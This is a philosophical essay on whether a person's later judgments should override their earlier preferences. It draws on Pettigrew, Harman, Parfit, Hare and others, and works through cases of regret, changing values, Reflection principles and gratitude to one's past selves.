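# Whether a Person's Later Self Has Authority over Their Earlier Preferences

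## How a person's judgments come to differ over time

People change their minds about what they want, so a choice that seemed right when they made it can seem wrong years later. Philosophers discuss such reversals mostly as problems about prudence, well-being and rational choice. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, describes a man who achieves every goal he set in his youth. In old age he looks back with disgust and regret, believing he wasted his youth on vain pursuits. He now considers a life he would once have called a success to be a failure. Checking which goals he reached can't settle the disagreement, because he reached them all.

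When a man's judgment in old age differs from his judgment in youth, it isn't obvious which should count. The older man knows how everything turned out, but the younger man had the goals and the time to pursue them. Saying that the later judgment has authority over the earlier preferences means that the younger man should have deferred to it if he had foreseen it.

The earlier self is the man in his youth, and the later self is the man in old age, each considered with the preferences he holds at that time. Both terms refer to one human being and do not imply that there are two persons.

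### Looking ahead and looking back

A person can come into conflict with their earlier preferences in two situations, and a rule that seems sensible in one may seem odd in the other. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) contains a good example of each.

Fernando's pension scheme has a charitable option that would give a tenth of his pension to effective charities after he retires. Signing up is irrevocable. He would like to sign up, but he knows that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Fernando is the choosing self, the self at the moment of decision. His retired self is a future judge of that decision, whose verdict he can only predict for now.

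For years Blandine wanted to play in a band, and she valued the emotional side of life very highly. Recently she gave all this up and committed herself to particle physics. On the same day, some friends invite her to join a new band and a university offers her a place to study physics. She knows what she used to want, so she has nothing to predict, but she must decide whether those past wishes should count in her decision at all.

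The slogan that the later self knows best implies that Fernando should defer to values he does not yet hold, and that Blandine may do as she likes, because she is the later self today. A person could consistently accept the slogan for Blandine and reject it for Fernando, on the ground that people should choose by the values they hold at the time. The two situations can also be stages of one conflict. If the pension scheme let Fernando withdraw, then on retirement he would be in Blandine's position, deciding whether to honour his younger self's wish.

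### Preferences and utilities

A preference is a comparison between two alternatives. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli explain that someone who strictly prefers hiking to watching a film wants to hike more than they want to watch the film, while someone who is indifferent wants both equally. They take preferences to be states of mind that cause choices. Many economists have instead used "preference" as shorthand for how people behave. That view does not fit regret well, since Bricker's old man cannot choose his youth again and so has no behaviour that could reveal what he now thinks of it.

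A utility function adds strength to the comparison by assigning each possible outcome a number that represents how strongly a person values it at a given time. In standard decision theory, the value of an option is the sum of its outcomes' numbers, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Suppose the chance of rain on a walk is 30%, and the walker gives 10 to staying dry with free hands, 8 to carrying an umbrella in any weather, and 0 to getting soaked. Leaving the umbrella at home comes to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and taking it comes to 8, so the walker should take it.

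The sum works because the walker's values stay the same throughout the walk, but Fernando's values change. Suppose that today he gives 9 to the charities getting the money and 2 to his children getting it, and that in retirement he will give 4 to the charities and 6 to the children. Signing scores higher on today's numbers and refusing scores higher on the later ones, and the formula doesn't specify which to use. Pettigrew lists the candidates: the values held at the time of the decision, those held when its main effects arrive, those that last longest, or a weighted mixture of past, present and future values. A 9 today and a 6 in retirement are comparable only if the two scales share a unit, and showing that they do requires an argument.

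### Why the verdict changes

When the old man says that he wasted his youth, several quite different things may have happened to him.

A person's judgment may change because they have learned something. Suppose a man spent thirty years building a factory and then found out that it had poisoned the river. He had cared about the river all along, and only his information changed. Strohmaier and Messerli separate changes like this from fundamental ones, in which what a person wants shifts without their learning anything new about something they already wanted. They think fundamental changes do occur, but acknowledge an older view that every apparent change of preference is really a change of information.

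A person's judgment may change because of a passing mood, and temptation is a familiar example. A woman decides at noon to leave a party by eleven that night. At eleven she badly wants to stay until three, and the next morning she wishes she had gone home. Few people would give her judgment at eleven special standing just because it came after her judgment at noon, so anyone who defends the later self has to say what else is required.

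A person's values may change over the years. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month in return for a free trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now, but expects to have lost the taste for it by then. Such a change need not involve a mistake. Values can also shift because the culture changes, or because of an event the person did not choose, such as the diagnosis of a chronic illness. Marrone (2023), in *Ordering Preferences*, mentions an arrogant colleague who mellows after a serious illness makes him feel his own frailty.

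A choice may itself change the values of the person who makes it. In Pettigrew's book, Aneri is deciding between training for the police and working as a conservation officer. Given her present values, she would find police work frustrating because it leaves little room for self-direction. But people tend to take on the values of their jobs, and if she joins the police she will probably come to value conformity more and find that the work suits her. Some such choices also involve what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, which teaches a person something they could not have known beforehand and changes their core preferences.

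*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) gives the simplest form of the structure. A philosopher must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life they take up. The numbers below, adapted from Bykvist, are one set that fits the case. Positive numbers stand for favouring a life and negative numbers for disfavouring it.

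| | Value given to the Oxford life | Value given to the fiddler's life |
|---|---|---|
| Judged while living in Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| Judged while living in Sweden | 6 | 8 |

Each row ranks the life actually lived above the other one. Bykvist also describes an unmarried person who will prefer whichever life they don't choose. Marrying would give them perfectionist standards that the marriage fails to meet, while staying single would leave their standards low and marriage attractive. In both cases, asking the later self is of limited help because the choice determines which later self will exist.

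Finally, the old man may remember badly. If he has forgotten how much he enjoyed the pursuits he now calls vain, he has lost information since his youth. Kahneman calls the self that evaluates a life from memory the "remembering self" and the self that lived through it the "experiencing self."

These causes often work together, and people find them hard to tell apart in their own case. Pettigrew writes that he has struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, and that he has watched some friends become parents and start to value time with their child above time with friends. A parent who says they are glad they had a child has learned a lot about parenthood, has probably also acquired a parent's values, and may have forgotten some of the worst nights, all of which can contribute to their approval.

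### Being better informed and having the final say

The cause of a change in judgment affects what sort of deference the new judgment deserves. A judgment has evidential authority when it deserves deference because it is more likely to be right about something both selves care about. The man who has learned about the river has this kind of authority. His younger self also wanted clean water and, shown the test results, would have had to agree. A judgment has practical authority when it settles what to do even though it is no better informed. A judgment can have either kind of authority without the other.

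A painter of twenty-five who is about to rent a freezing studio might know that at sixty she will accurately report that her years there were miserable. Both selves care about comfort, and the older one knows better how uncomfortable the studio is. But the younger one can accept the report and still ask whether the pictures are worth the misery, and the report doesn't settle that question if she values painting more than she will at sixty. Her later judgment then has evidential authority about the discomfort, but it doesn't follow that it has practical authority over whether she rents the studio.

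Practical authority without evidential authority is just as easy to find. If Fernando signs the contract, his decision will control his money when he is older, and he will have no way out, even though he will by then know far more about how his children are doing and what they need. Whether a person's earlier decisions should bind them when no contract does is a separate and disputed question.

Part of the appeal of the later self comes from running the two together. Hindsight often brings knowledge, so it is tempting to treat every later judgment as a correction. Where only the person's values have changed, there may be no shared question on which the later self is more likely to be right. (Someone who thinks that values themselves can be correct or mistaken will dispute this, and will say that the old man may have discovered what was worth wanting.)

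### Hare's distinction

Much of this debate uses the vocabulary of R. M. Hare, a British moral philosopher. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he sorted preferences by when the person has them and when the thing preferred would happen. A now-for-now preference is a present preference about the present. A now-for-then preference is a present preference about what happens at another time. A then-for-then preference is one the person has at that other time about what happens then.

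Fernando's wish for a quiet evening today is now-for-now. His wish that the charities get the money when he retires is now-for-then. The wish he will have in retirement, that his children get it, is then-for-then. The now-for-then wish is not a forecast, because he may predict his future preference perfectly and still want something else to happen.

Hare at one stage proposed a rule for such conflicts, the requirement of prudence. As Hajdin (1990) quotes it in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, people should always have an overriding preference now for maximising the satisfaction of their now-for-now and then-for-then preferences. The rule omits now-for-then preferences. If we assume for the moment that the earlier numbers share a scale, adding Fernando's present and future valuations gives 13 to the charities and 8 to the children, so he should sign. Hare's requirement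 excludes his present valuation of what happens in retirement, which leaves 4 for the charities and 6 for the children, so he should not sign.

The requirement looks reasonable for Erik and his theme park, but much less so for Bykvist's example of a person who wants to be honest in the future, even if by then they have become dishonest and no longer care. Bykvist's explanation is that only some preferences are conditional on their own persistence. Erik presumably wants the trip only if he will still want it when the day comes, so once he knows that he won't, his earlier and later preferences barely conflict. Ideals don't usually carry that condition. The person who values honesty does not regard a future loss of interest in it as a reason to stop caring now.

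Ingmar Persson raised a different difficulty, which Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, finds convincing. Suppose someone expects to want something later only because their grasp of the facts will have deteriorated. Deferring to that preference would be imprudent. For Persson, then, it matters whether the preference changes because the person has more in view or less, which is a question about evidential authority.

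Hare could answer that a preference based on confusion is irrational and therefore excluded from the calculation. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that this does not solve the underlying problem. Hare counts a preference as rational if it would survive full exposure to facts and logic, but the result depends on who is exposed to them. A preference that would not survive in the person as they are now might survive in the person they will become. According to Rønnow-Rasmussen, Hare came to think that his theory did not need the requirement that preferences be rational. The distinction between the kinds of preference does not depend on that requirement.

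### What is good for a person and who may decide

The discussion so far has involved two questions: which outcome is better for the person, and who has the right to choose. Bykvist asks the first about the philosopher and the fiddler, but answering it does not settle the second.

In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen describes Tom, who has inherited his parents' house and does not mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed selling. She recently changed her mind and now has some interest in a sale, though her old preference was stronger than her new one. Rønnow-Rasmussen uses the case to ask whether there is value in fulfilling a preference that its owner has given up, and sets aside whether refusing to sell might be paternalistic. Paternalism is a separate question, because Tom could be sure that keeping the house would be better for his sister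 and still think that he should go by what she says today.

Tom and his sister's case involves at least two people, so the ordinary objections to paternalism can apply. If Fernando signs, he restricts only himself. One can describe him as making a decision about his own money, which is about as clear a right as anyone has, or as a man of working age overruling the pensioner he will become, who will have no chance to object. Both descriptions fit the same facts, which don't establish whether the pensioner will be better or worse off.

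## The case for the later self as the better-informed judge

The simplest argument for the later self is that it has more information. Fernando can only guess how his children and the charities will fare. As a pensioner, he will have seen what happened to them, and he may still remember what he knew when he made the choice.

The later self has lived in more conditions than the earlier self. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the more valuable of two pleasures is the one preferred by all or nearly all people who have experienced both. A mother seems to qualify as a judge of parenthood by this standard, because she has lived both with and without a child. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Ten years in a job expose a person to the facts about it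 more vividly than any description could, so someone who is still glad of the job has passed something like Brandt's test.

Both tests favour the later self less than they first seem to. Mill's judges have tried both pleasures they compare, but someone looking back on a choice has usually tried only one of the options. If Aneri joins the police, she will know what policing is like and what her life was like before it, but she will never know what ten years as a conservation officer would have been like. Brandt's test faces the difficulty Rønnow-Rasmussen raised about Hare, since Aneri's wish to be a police officer might fail the test today and pass it in ten years.

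### Reflection about belief

The idea of deferring to a better-placed later self is most precise in the theory of belief. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed Reflection, the principle that a person's confidence now should match the confidence they expect to have later. In Pettigrew's example, a woman who is certain that tomorrow she will be 70% confident of rain on Saturday should be 70% confident today. If she thinks she is equally likely to end up at 60% or 70%, she should be at 65%. She should treat her later self as an expert because tomorrow she will have all of today's evidence and a day's more.

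In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) defends a more general version, in which a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions they think they may come to hold. He imagines a forecaster who announces at six in the evening that the chance of rain is 50%, although his own procedures guarantee that his eight o'clock bulletin will put it below 20%, whatever data arrive overnight. The forecaster needs no new data to see that the evening forecast is too high.

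A forecaster who revises his opinions in the standard way, by conditioning on new evidence, cannot make the mistake of holding an estimate outside the range of those he might hold later. Suppose he thinks in the evening that there is a 40% chance a front will arrive overnight, and that rain is 80% likely if it does and 10% likely if it doesn't. His evening estimate of the chance of rain should then be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38. This is an average of his two possible morning estimates, 80% and 10%, weighted by how likely each is, so it has to fall between them.

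Van Fraassen also applies the constraint to values. A boy called Pierino owns blocks and marbles. Today he values one block at three marbles, but he knows that in a year he will value one marble at three blocks. So he will trade three marbles for one block today, and nine blocks for three marbles in a year. He will then have as many marbles as he started with and eight fewer blocks, a loss he could have foreseen. To be safe from such losses, he must keep today's valuation within the range of those he may come to have.

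Van Fraassen later stopped relying on arguments of this kind, though he still found them helpful as illustrations. In any case, the trades don't show that next year's ratio is the right one, since Pierino would also avoid the loss if he kept today's ratio next year. The example gives him a reason to keep his valuations stable, and deferring to his later self is only one way to do that.

### Later opinions that deserve no deference

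Reflection has some well-known counterexamples. A man who has just swallowed hallucinogenic mushrooms may know from experience that in ten minutes he will be very confident that he is floating in outer space. As Pettigrew points out, this gives him no reason to believe it now. Ulysses knows that steering towards the rocks would be disastrous, but also that he will think otherwise while the Sirens sing. Van Fraassen discusses William Talbott's more ordinary case of someone who is sure he ate a croissant this morning but knows that in a year he will have forgotten and will think it unlikely.

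Van Fraassen defends the principle against all of these. He describes a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency turns people into materialists, and that his own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. The scientist should resolve to change his mind only for good reasons, rather than calmly predict his own conversion. If the deficiency will make this impossible, then whatever he says about materialism in five years will be a symptom rather than his opinion, so Reflection does not apply to it. The man with the croissant should plan to have no definite opinion about that morning. Green and Hitchcock (1994), in *Reflections on reflection*, also argue that the principle is less counterintuitive than it looks once properly interpreted. Richard Jeffrey preferred to amend it to cover only changes of mind that the person now regards as reasonable. On either approach, a drugged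 or bewitched later self has no authority.

According to Pettigrew, even the amended principle requires too much deference. Suppose the evidence about a stock market crash makes any confidence between 44% and 47% reasonable. An investor starts at 45% and drifts over two hours to 46% without learning anything. The drift is reasonable, but knowing in advance that she will end up at 46% does not oblige her to start there, because her later self will be no better informed.

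Pettigrew instead treats a later opinion much like another person's, as evidence that is worth as much as it is reliable. He borrows an example from Titelbaum and Kopec in which ten people reason from the same evidence by different methods. On every question, nine of them reach the right answer and one reaches the wrong one, and nobody can predict who that will be. One of the ten concludes that a hypothesis is true, so she is 90% confident of it. She then asks another of the ten at random, who disagrees. If she is in the majority, the chance of picking the one dissenter was 1 in 9, and if she is the dissenter, disagreement was certain. The two possibilities are equally likely (0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1), so her confidence should drop to 50%. If the other person had agreed with her, she should have become certain.

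Pettigrew then imagines that the other nine are her own future selves. She should still not copy the opinion she hears. When the future self disagrees with her, she should move halfway towards its opinion, and when it agrees, she should become more confident than either of them was.

### Harman's principle for desires

People often decide to do something because they predict they will be glad they did it. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) asks what could make this good reasoning and formulates a principle that might lie behind it, Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if someone reasonably believes that she will reasonably prefer something in the future, and that she won't then be in a worse epistemic or evaluative position than she is now, she should prefer it now. Harman argues that the principle is false.

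By a preference Harman means what a person wants all things considered. To be glad of a choice, in her sense, is to prefer what happened to what would have happened otherwise, and it need not involve feeling happy. The conditions do the following work:

- The person must have good grounds for predicting the preference. Since people are usually glad of an act only if they have done it, she can often make the prediction only once she has settled on the act.
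- The later preference must be reasonable. Harman imagines a drug that leads people to make terrible choices and to be delighted with them. Their delight would be no reason to take it.
- The later epistemic position, which concerns the facts, must be no worse. An explorer who knows that an expedition will supply misleading evidence of its own success can't appeal to how satisfied she will be.
- The later evaluative position, which concerns the ability to judge what is worth wanting, must be no worse either. This would exclude a later self who had simply grown callous.

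When these conditions hold, the principle implies that she *should* have the preference now. Harman also considers a weaker version, which implies only that it would be reasonable to have it. Both versions require the later self to be no worse placed, which is easier to satisfy than a requirement to be better placed, and Pettigrew's drifting investor satisfies it.

Harman tests the reasoning on several examples. In the Paper Argument, she is deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film, and she concludes that she should work because she will be glad tomorrow if she does.

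In the Deafness Argument, the parents of a deaf baby can choose a cochlear implant that would let him understand speech. They have deaf friends whose deafness has shaped their lives and characters, and who do not wish they had been cured. The parents foresee that if they refuse the implant, they will love the man their son becomes and not wish him different, so they conclude that they should refuse it.

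In the Teenage Mother Argument, a fourteen-year-old girl foresees that if she conceives now, she will love her child and be glad she did not wait. In the Army Argument, someone is considering joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. They now like their habit of challenging authority and don't mind what others call their laziness. The army would make them tough and respectful of authority, and they would come to value those traits.

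Harman accepts the first argument and rejects the other three, though she concedes that the Army Argument's fault is harder to see. None of them relies on a drug or misleading evidence. Her verdict on deafness is the most contentious because it rests on her view that deafness closes off more than deaf culture provides, which many deaf advocates deny. She can refute Reflection for Desires with the more modest claim that the parents are not required to prefer refusing. The fourteen-year-old is an easier counterexample, since few people think she ought to want a baby now.

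### Glad either way

Something must be wrong with the girl's reasoning, because she could also use it to conclude that she should wait rather than conceive now. If she waits, she will have a different child in her twenties, whom Harman calls Tommy. She will love Tommy and be glad she waited, since otherwise he would not exist. So she will approve of whichever choice she makes.

Harman also rejects the natural reply that both choices are reasonable. The girl's life will go so much better if she waits that conceiving now would be unreasonable, even though she would later be glad of it. Harman uses the same case as her counterexample to the weaker version of the principle.

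Choosing the option that would make a person gladder does not help either. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and is only just managing. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary has no more children, she will be mildly glad of her prudence. If she has a fifth, she will love the child and find the thought of its not existing unbearable, so she will approve more intensely of the worse choice.

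Pettigrew thinks the reasoning leaves out what the person wants now and compares the wrong future values. He imagines choosing between a bleak novel and a frothy one, with no present preference for either. Whichever he reads will absorb him so much that he will be glad he read it, but the bleak one will lower his spirits and the frothy one will lift them. Suppose that after the bleak novel he would value having read it at 3 and having read the frothy one at 1, and that after the frothy novel he would value having read it at 9 and having read the bleak one at 5. The prediction that he will be glad he read the bleak novel rests on comparing 3 with 1. Pettigrew thinks he should compare 3 with 9, because those are the values each choice would have for the self who lives with it.

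On his view, even unanimous later preferences can mislead. Suppose one pill makes a person love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream slightly more, while another makes him hate lemon sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less. A cafeteria offers two menus, the first pill followed by sorbet or the second pill followed by ice cream. He will prefer ice cream whichever menu he picks, yet he should obviously pick the sorbet, because he will love it. A defender of hindsight could answer that after the sorbet he would not really wish he had chosen the other *menu*, since he would then have eaten an ice cream he hated. That reply seems right about desserts, where people want what they will enjoy, but it is less convincing where the later preference is an ideal that does not depend on the person's tastes.

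Harman leaves open a related principle, that someone should do an act if she knows she will be glad she did it and would regret not doing it. Her examples don't refute this principle, because in them the person would be glad of whichever choice she made. The principle would fail if an experience could give someone a reasonable aversion to a choice that was best in every respect, much as love can give someone a reasonable attachment to a choice that was not. Harman does not claim to have found such a case.

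### Attachment to a child or a life

Harman thinks a mother who is glad she didn't wait to have a child may still see that waiting would have been better, and that she would have loved a child born later just as much. She prefers things as they are because she loves the child she has, and Harman considers that preference entirely reasonable. Harman therefore thinks it is a mistake to say that love has distorted the mother's judgment and kept her from seeing that she should have waited.

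This does not mean that the girl should have had the same preference at fourteen. She has since come to love her child, but her information and her ability to judge may be the same as before. Before the child existed, she had no attachment that could justify preferring the worse outcome. The parents of a deaf baby are in a similar position. They love their son, but not yet as the particular man he may become. In the army example, the recruit's approval would come from a character they do not yet have.

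Harman explains why Reflection might hold for beliefs but fail for desires. Beliefs all aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter does not depend on who is considering it, so a later belief can correct an earlier one. But reasonable preferences do not all aim at the best outcome, and a person's loves and character can change what it is reasonable for them to prefer.

Harman thinks the point also applies to a case of Derek Parfit's that doesn't involve love. A patient will have either a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday he prefers the Sunday operation. On Sunday morning he wakes up confused, unsure whether he has already had the Saturday operation, and hopes that he has, because then the pain would be over. Harman finds neither preference unreasonable. Philosophers who regard this bias towards the future as irrational will not accept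 the example, but it shows how ordinary such reversals of preference are.

A defender of Reflection for Desires could reply that the principle never applied to the mother, because love puts her in a worse evaluative position. But then parents would not be competent judges of parenthood, and the testimony of people who have lived with a choice would count least on the subjects where hindsight seemed most valuable.

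The philosopher R. Jay Wallace extends the idea from a loved person to a whole life in *The View from Here* (2013). He starts from Bernard Williams's paper "Moral Luck", which discusses the relationship between justification, regret and affirmation. Triablogue's *The limits of regret* (2019) summarises the book's central thesis as the claim that a person who affirms their present life may also have to affirm past events that made it possible, including events they believe were wrong at the time. Affirming an event means not wanting it to have been otherwise.

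The man whose factory poisoned the river now knows that he should never have built it. If he met his wife at the factory, though, he can't wish it away without wishing away his marriage, and he may be unable to do that. His knowledge about the river is a good reason for a younger man in his position not to build, but his inability to wish the past different is not a reason for anyone to build, because it depends on a marriage the younger man does not have.

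### One correct standard of value

Some philosophers would say that preferences do have a common aim. Pettigrew calls one such view the One True Utility Solution, and Ralph Wedgwood defends something like it. On this view, there is a single correct utility function, and a person's own utilities are their best estimate of it. If someone is unsure which of several utility functions is correct, the value they give to an outcome is the average of its values under those functions, weighted by their confidence in each.

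On this view, a change of values is always a change of belief about what is valuable. When Blandine stops caring about music, she also comes to believe that it is worth less than physics. New parents often talk this way, saying that holding their baby taught them the importance of family. The later self can be right or wrong about what is valuable, so its judgment counts as evidence but does not settle the question.

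Pettigrew gives the example of Effie, who is twenty and wondering whether to become a soldier. She considers two standards equally likely to be correct. A soldier's life is worth 9 by one standard and 1 by the other, and civilian life is worth 5 by both. So she now values soldiering at 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 and is indifferent. She expects that by thirty she will be 90% confident of one standard or the other, with equal chances of each. She will then value soldiering at either 8.2 or 1.8, which average 5. Her present estimate already includes everything she expects to learn, so she doesn't have to choose between her present values and her future ones.

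Fernando's case is harder to fit into this account, because he knows which way his opinion will move. If he expected to discover good reasons for favouring his children, he should already be persuaded. Pettigrew thinks it more natural to suppose that Fernando's opinion will drift for no good reason, in which case he should ignore the drift and sign. Fernando's partner, Franklin, now ranks health charities above educational ones and expects to reverse the order by retirement, though he considers both rankings reasonable. On this view, he should treat his later ranking as he would a sensible friend's disagreement, revise his opinion as far as that warrants, and then act on the result.

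If Franklin and his older self are trying to get the same thing right, Franklin takes the older man seriously by weighing his opinion as evidence, and the older man could not fairly complain about that. If they simply want different things, the older man could object that Franklin had studied his wishes and then disregarded them.

Pettigrew's main objection is that the view requires too many facts about value. He accepts that some exist, for example that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But the view also requires correct answers to whether physics is better than playing in a band, whether self-direction is better than conformity, and exactly how much better. He finds it extremely implausible that such answers exist. This is more an appeal to intuition than a proof, and it doesn't rule out a partial standard that ranks some lives but not others. Under such a standard,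 Bricker's old man could have discovered that his youthful goals were vain, but it wouldn't follow that Blandine has discovered anything about music.

The mother in Harman's example raises a separate difficulty, because she believes that waiting to have a child would have been better but still prefers not to have waited. If preferences were only estimates of what is best by a single standard, she would be contradicting herself. A defender of the view must either accept that she is contradicting herself or build her attachment to her child into the standard. The standard would then give different answers before and after the birth, and deferring to the later answer would again need a separate justification.

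### When deferring to hindsight is sound

Harman thinks that expecting to be glad of an act is usually a good sign that it is worth doing. If she works on her paper, for example, things will go better in the ways she already cares about. That is why she should work and why she will be glad, but the gladness does not make working the right choice. Pettigrew holds that even this argument from future gladness is incomplete without premises about what the person wants now and how much they would value each option after choosing it. Their views are closer than they sound, since Harman does not claim that the argument is conclusive.

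She lists several things that can defeat the inference. The gladness may be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, come from love for someone, or come from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. People who rely on their future gladness despite knowing that one of these applies are reasoning badly, but those who have no idea that it applies are only unlucky.

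The earlier examples suggest further conditions. The two selves must care about the same thing, as the factory owner's did about clean water. The later self must know more about it and still remember what the earlier self knew. The later self must also approve of the choice because its outcome is good, which isn't the case if the person would have approved just as warmly of a worse choice.

Harman's example of choosing between two jobs shows how these conditions apply. One job pays very well but takes eighty hours a week. The other pays less, though enough, and leaves time for the family. A woman who predicts that she will be glad she took the second may be noticing how much her family already matters to her, now that she has stopped thinking about the salary. In that case she should trust the prediction. But she may care mainly about her career now, and expect to be glad only because years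 of shorter hours will have changed her priorities. Then she has predicted what she will come to want, and she still has to decide how much that should count.

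## The case for earlier wishes and commitments

When he was young, Derek Parfit most wanted to be a poet. In a passage that Pettigrew quotes, he explains that he wanted to be one even if he later stopped wanting to. He did stop, and he asks whether his earlier desire still gives him any reason to write poems. Hare wanted to drive trains when he was a small boy. He imagines graduating in classics, preparing for a doctorate in Greek literature, and then unexpectedly being offered a job as an engine-driver. Like Blandine, both men are looking back at an ambition they have given up.

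Most people's first reaction is that old ambitions count for nothing. Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. He imagined a six-year-old who decides he would like to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. If he doesn't want to when the day comes, he surely has no reason to do it. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) argues that if old desires kept their force, people would have to make sacrifices now for things they used to want, and would be imprudent not to keep track of how long they had wanted each one.

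### Why a lapsed wish might not count

The six-year-old's wish is easy to set aside because he, like Erik with his theme park, presumably wants the ride only if he will still want it when the day comes. But in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her life's ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, although he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will fade. He wants her to succeed even if he no longer cares by then.

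In his main example, a man's two strongest desires for fifty years are that Venice be saved and that he help save it. He works for the cause and makes regular payments to a preservation fund. Then, with only a few years left to live, he develops a new passion and stops caring about the city. If all the desires of his life count equally, adjusted for strength and duration, his fifty years of caring about Venice may well outweigh his reasons for using the money in any other way. It would then be irrational for him to stop paying, even though he will never care about Venice again.

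Few people would accept that conclusion. One way to avoid it is to say that the man in the example has changed his mind about what is worth wanting, and that people can ignore desires that rested on ideals they now reject. Parfit finds this plausible within limits. It would also explain why the wishes of the dead might deserve more respect than lapsed wishes, since the dead never changed their minds. But many simple desires don't rest on ideals, and people sometimes regard their own change of mind as a corruption. The man may also have just lost interest in Venice, without concluding that it isn't worth saving.

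The appeal to a change of mind supports whichever self is choosing, not the later self in particular. Parfit borrows an example from Thomas Nagel in which a young man values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years' time. If he can ignore his past ideals because he now rejects them, he can ignore his future ideals for the same reason. The argument therefore leads towards present-aim theory, on which reasons depend on what a person wants or values at the time of acting.

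Parfit argues that people have no reason to fulfil desires they no longer care about. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper doubts Parfit's case for this claim. Luper also argues that the claim does not commit Parfit to the view that nothing that happens after a person's death can matter to their desires. Inferring this from the fact that the dead don't care about anything relies, according to Luper, on an ambiguity.

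### Whether fulfilling an old wish does any good

On one popular theory of well-being, people benefit whenever they get what they want, even if they never find out. Old wishes pose a problem for this theory. In *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, Choo (2025) gives the example of Gary, who at twenty-one loves Japanese culture and wants to live in Japan one day. By his late twenties he has lost all interest, though he has nothing against the place. When he is thirty, his company sends him there for two years. Choo thinks that living in Japan does not in itself make Gary better off.

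The philosopher Dale Dorsey disagrees. He thinks something can be good for a person at a given time only if it appeals to them at that time. Gary doesn't care about Japan at thirty, so the posting can't benefit him then. Dorsey therefore places the benefit at twenty-one, when Gary had the desire. He argues that because of the later posting, Gary's life was going better at twenty-one than it would have been if he had never gone. Choo objects that at twenty-one Gary still didn't have what he wanted, and wouldn't have it for years.

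Franklin-Hall has a more troubling objection. Suppose a patient who is now permanently unconscious wanted for most of his life to be kept alive no matter what, but changed his mind last year. If satisfying past desires is good for people, and desires count for more the longer they last, then keeping him alive may be better for him than letting him die. Dorsey could reply that a view about what is good for the patient doesn't settle whose instructions the doctors should follow. That would protect the patient's latest decision, but it would still be odd to think the doctors were harming him by respecting it.

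Bykvist's point about ideals such as honesty gives the defender of old wishes some help, since nobody can dismiss such an ideal just because the person no longer holds it. But it doesn't follow that fulfilling the ideal benefits the person who once held it. Choo lists Bykvist among the philosophers who think people don't benefit when a desire about the future comes true after they have lost it.

On Choo's own theory, a later self can benefit from how things went earlier, but an earlier self's hopes for the future bring no benefit once they have lapsed. For example, Helen sang karaoke at university and didn't care whether she sang well. At fifty she takes up singing seriously and wants to have sung well back then. Choo thinks that if she did, this is good for her at fifty. If Choo is right, the later self has an advantage when it comes to well-being, and a defence of lapsed wishes will need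 a basis other than well-being.

### What people owe to the selves who made sacrifices

Pettigrew finds that basis in gratitude. He wants to refute the claim that people should never give any weight to their past values, so he needs only one case in which doing so is reasonable.

Pettigrew starts with Roshni, whose grandmother worked long hours in manual jobs to put Roshni's mother through school, and later put aside her painting and country walks to teach Roshni poetry, music and mathematics. The grandmother has just died. She never said that she wanted Roshni to go to university, but Roshni knows that she did. Roshni is leaning slightly against going, and Pettigrew thinks nobody would criticise her for letting her grandmother's wish tip the balance. Blandine, similarly, has benefited from the efforts of her earlier selves, who stayed in to practise and study when they could have been out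 with friends. Without their work she wouldn't have a place to study physics, so it seems just as reasonable for her to give some weight to what they wanted.

But Roshni's grandmother died still wanting her to go to university, whereas Blandine gave up her own ambition. Pettigrew replies that we can think of Blandine as a group whose members are her selves at different times. On his view, the selves who wanted to be musicians stopped existing with their values intact, so they never gave anything up. People do sometimes say that they were a different person in the past, but Pettigrew's reply requires much more than using "earlier self" as a name for Blandine at an earlier time. Someone who sees her as one woman who changed her mind has no reason to accept his reply.

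People who believe in a single correct standard of value will also think the cases differ. On their view, Blandine already took her past opinions into account when she formed her present ones, while Roshni may still learn something from her grandmother's. Pettigrew answers that on this view it shouldn't matter whether the grandmother made sacrifices, since they don't make her opinion more reliable, yet most people would say it does matter.

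Pettigrew also argues that giving weight to past values is sometimes a duty. Under his Beneficiary Principle, a self who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by past selves must give some weight to their preferences. Bigger sacrifices create a stronger duty and require more weight. If the later self didn't ask for the benefit or couldn't refuse it, the duty is weaker, but the weight stays the same. Robert Nozick objected to similar principles, arguing that you can't throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. Pettigrew replies that people can have duties that nobody may force them to fulfill.

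People who do favours to put others in their debt also pose a problem for the principle. Pettigrew responds that these favours aren't sacrifices, because someone makes a sacrifice only if they expect nothing in return and would get nothing even if their intentions succeeded. So if Roshni's grandmother taught her so that she would go to university, the teaching was an investment, and Roshni owes her nothing under the principle, but it was a sacrifice if the aim was to make Roshni able to choose.

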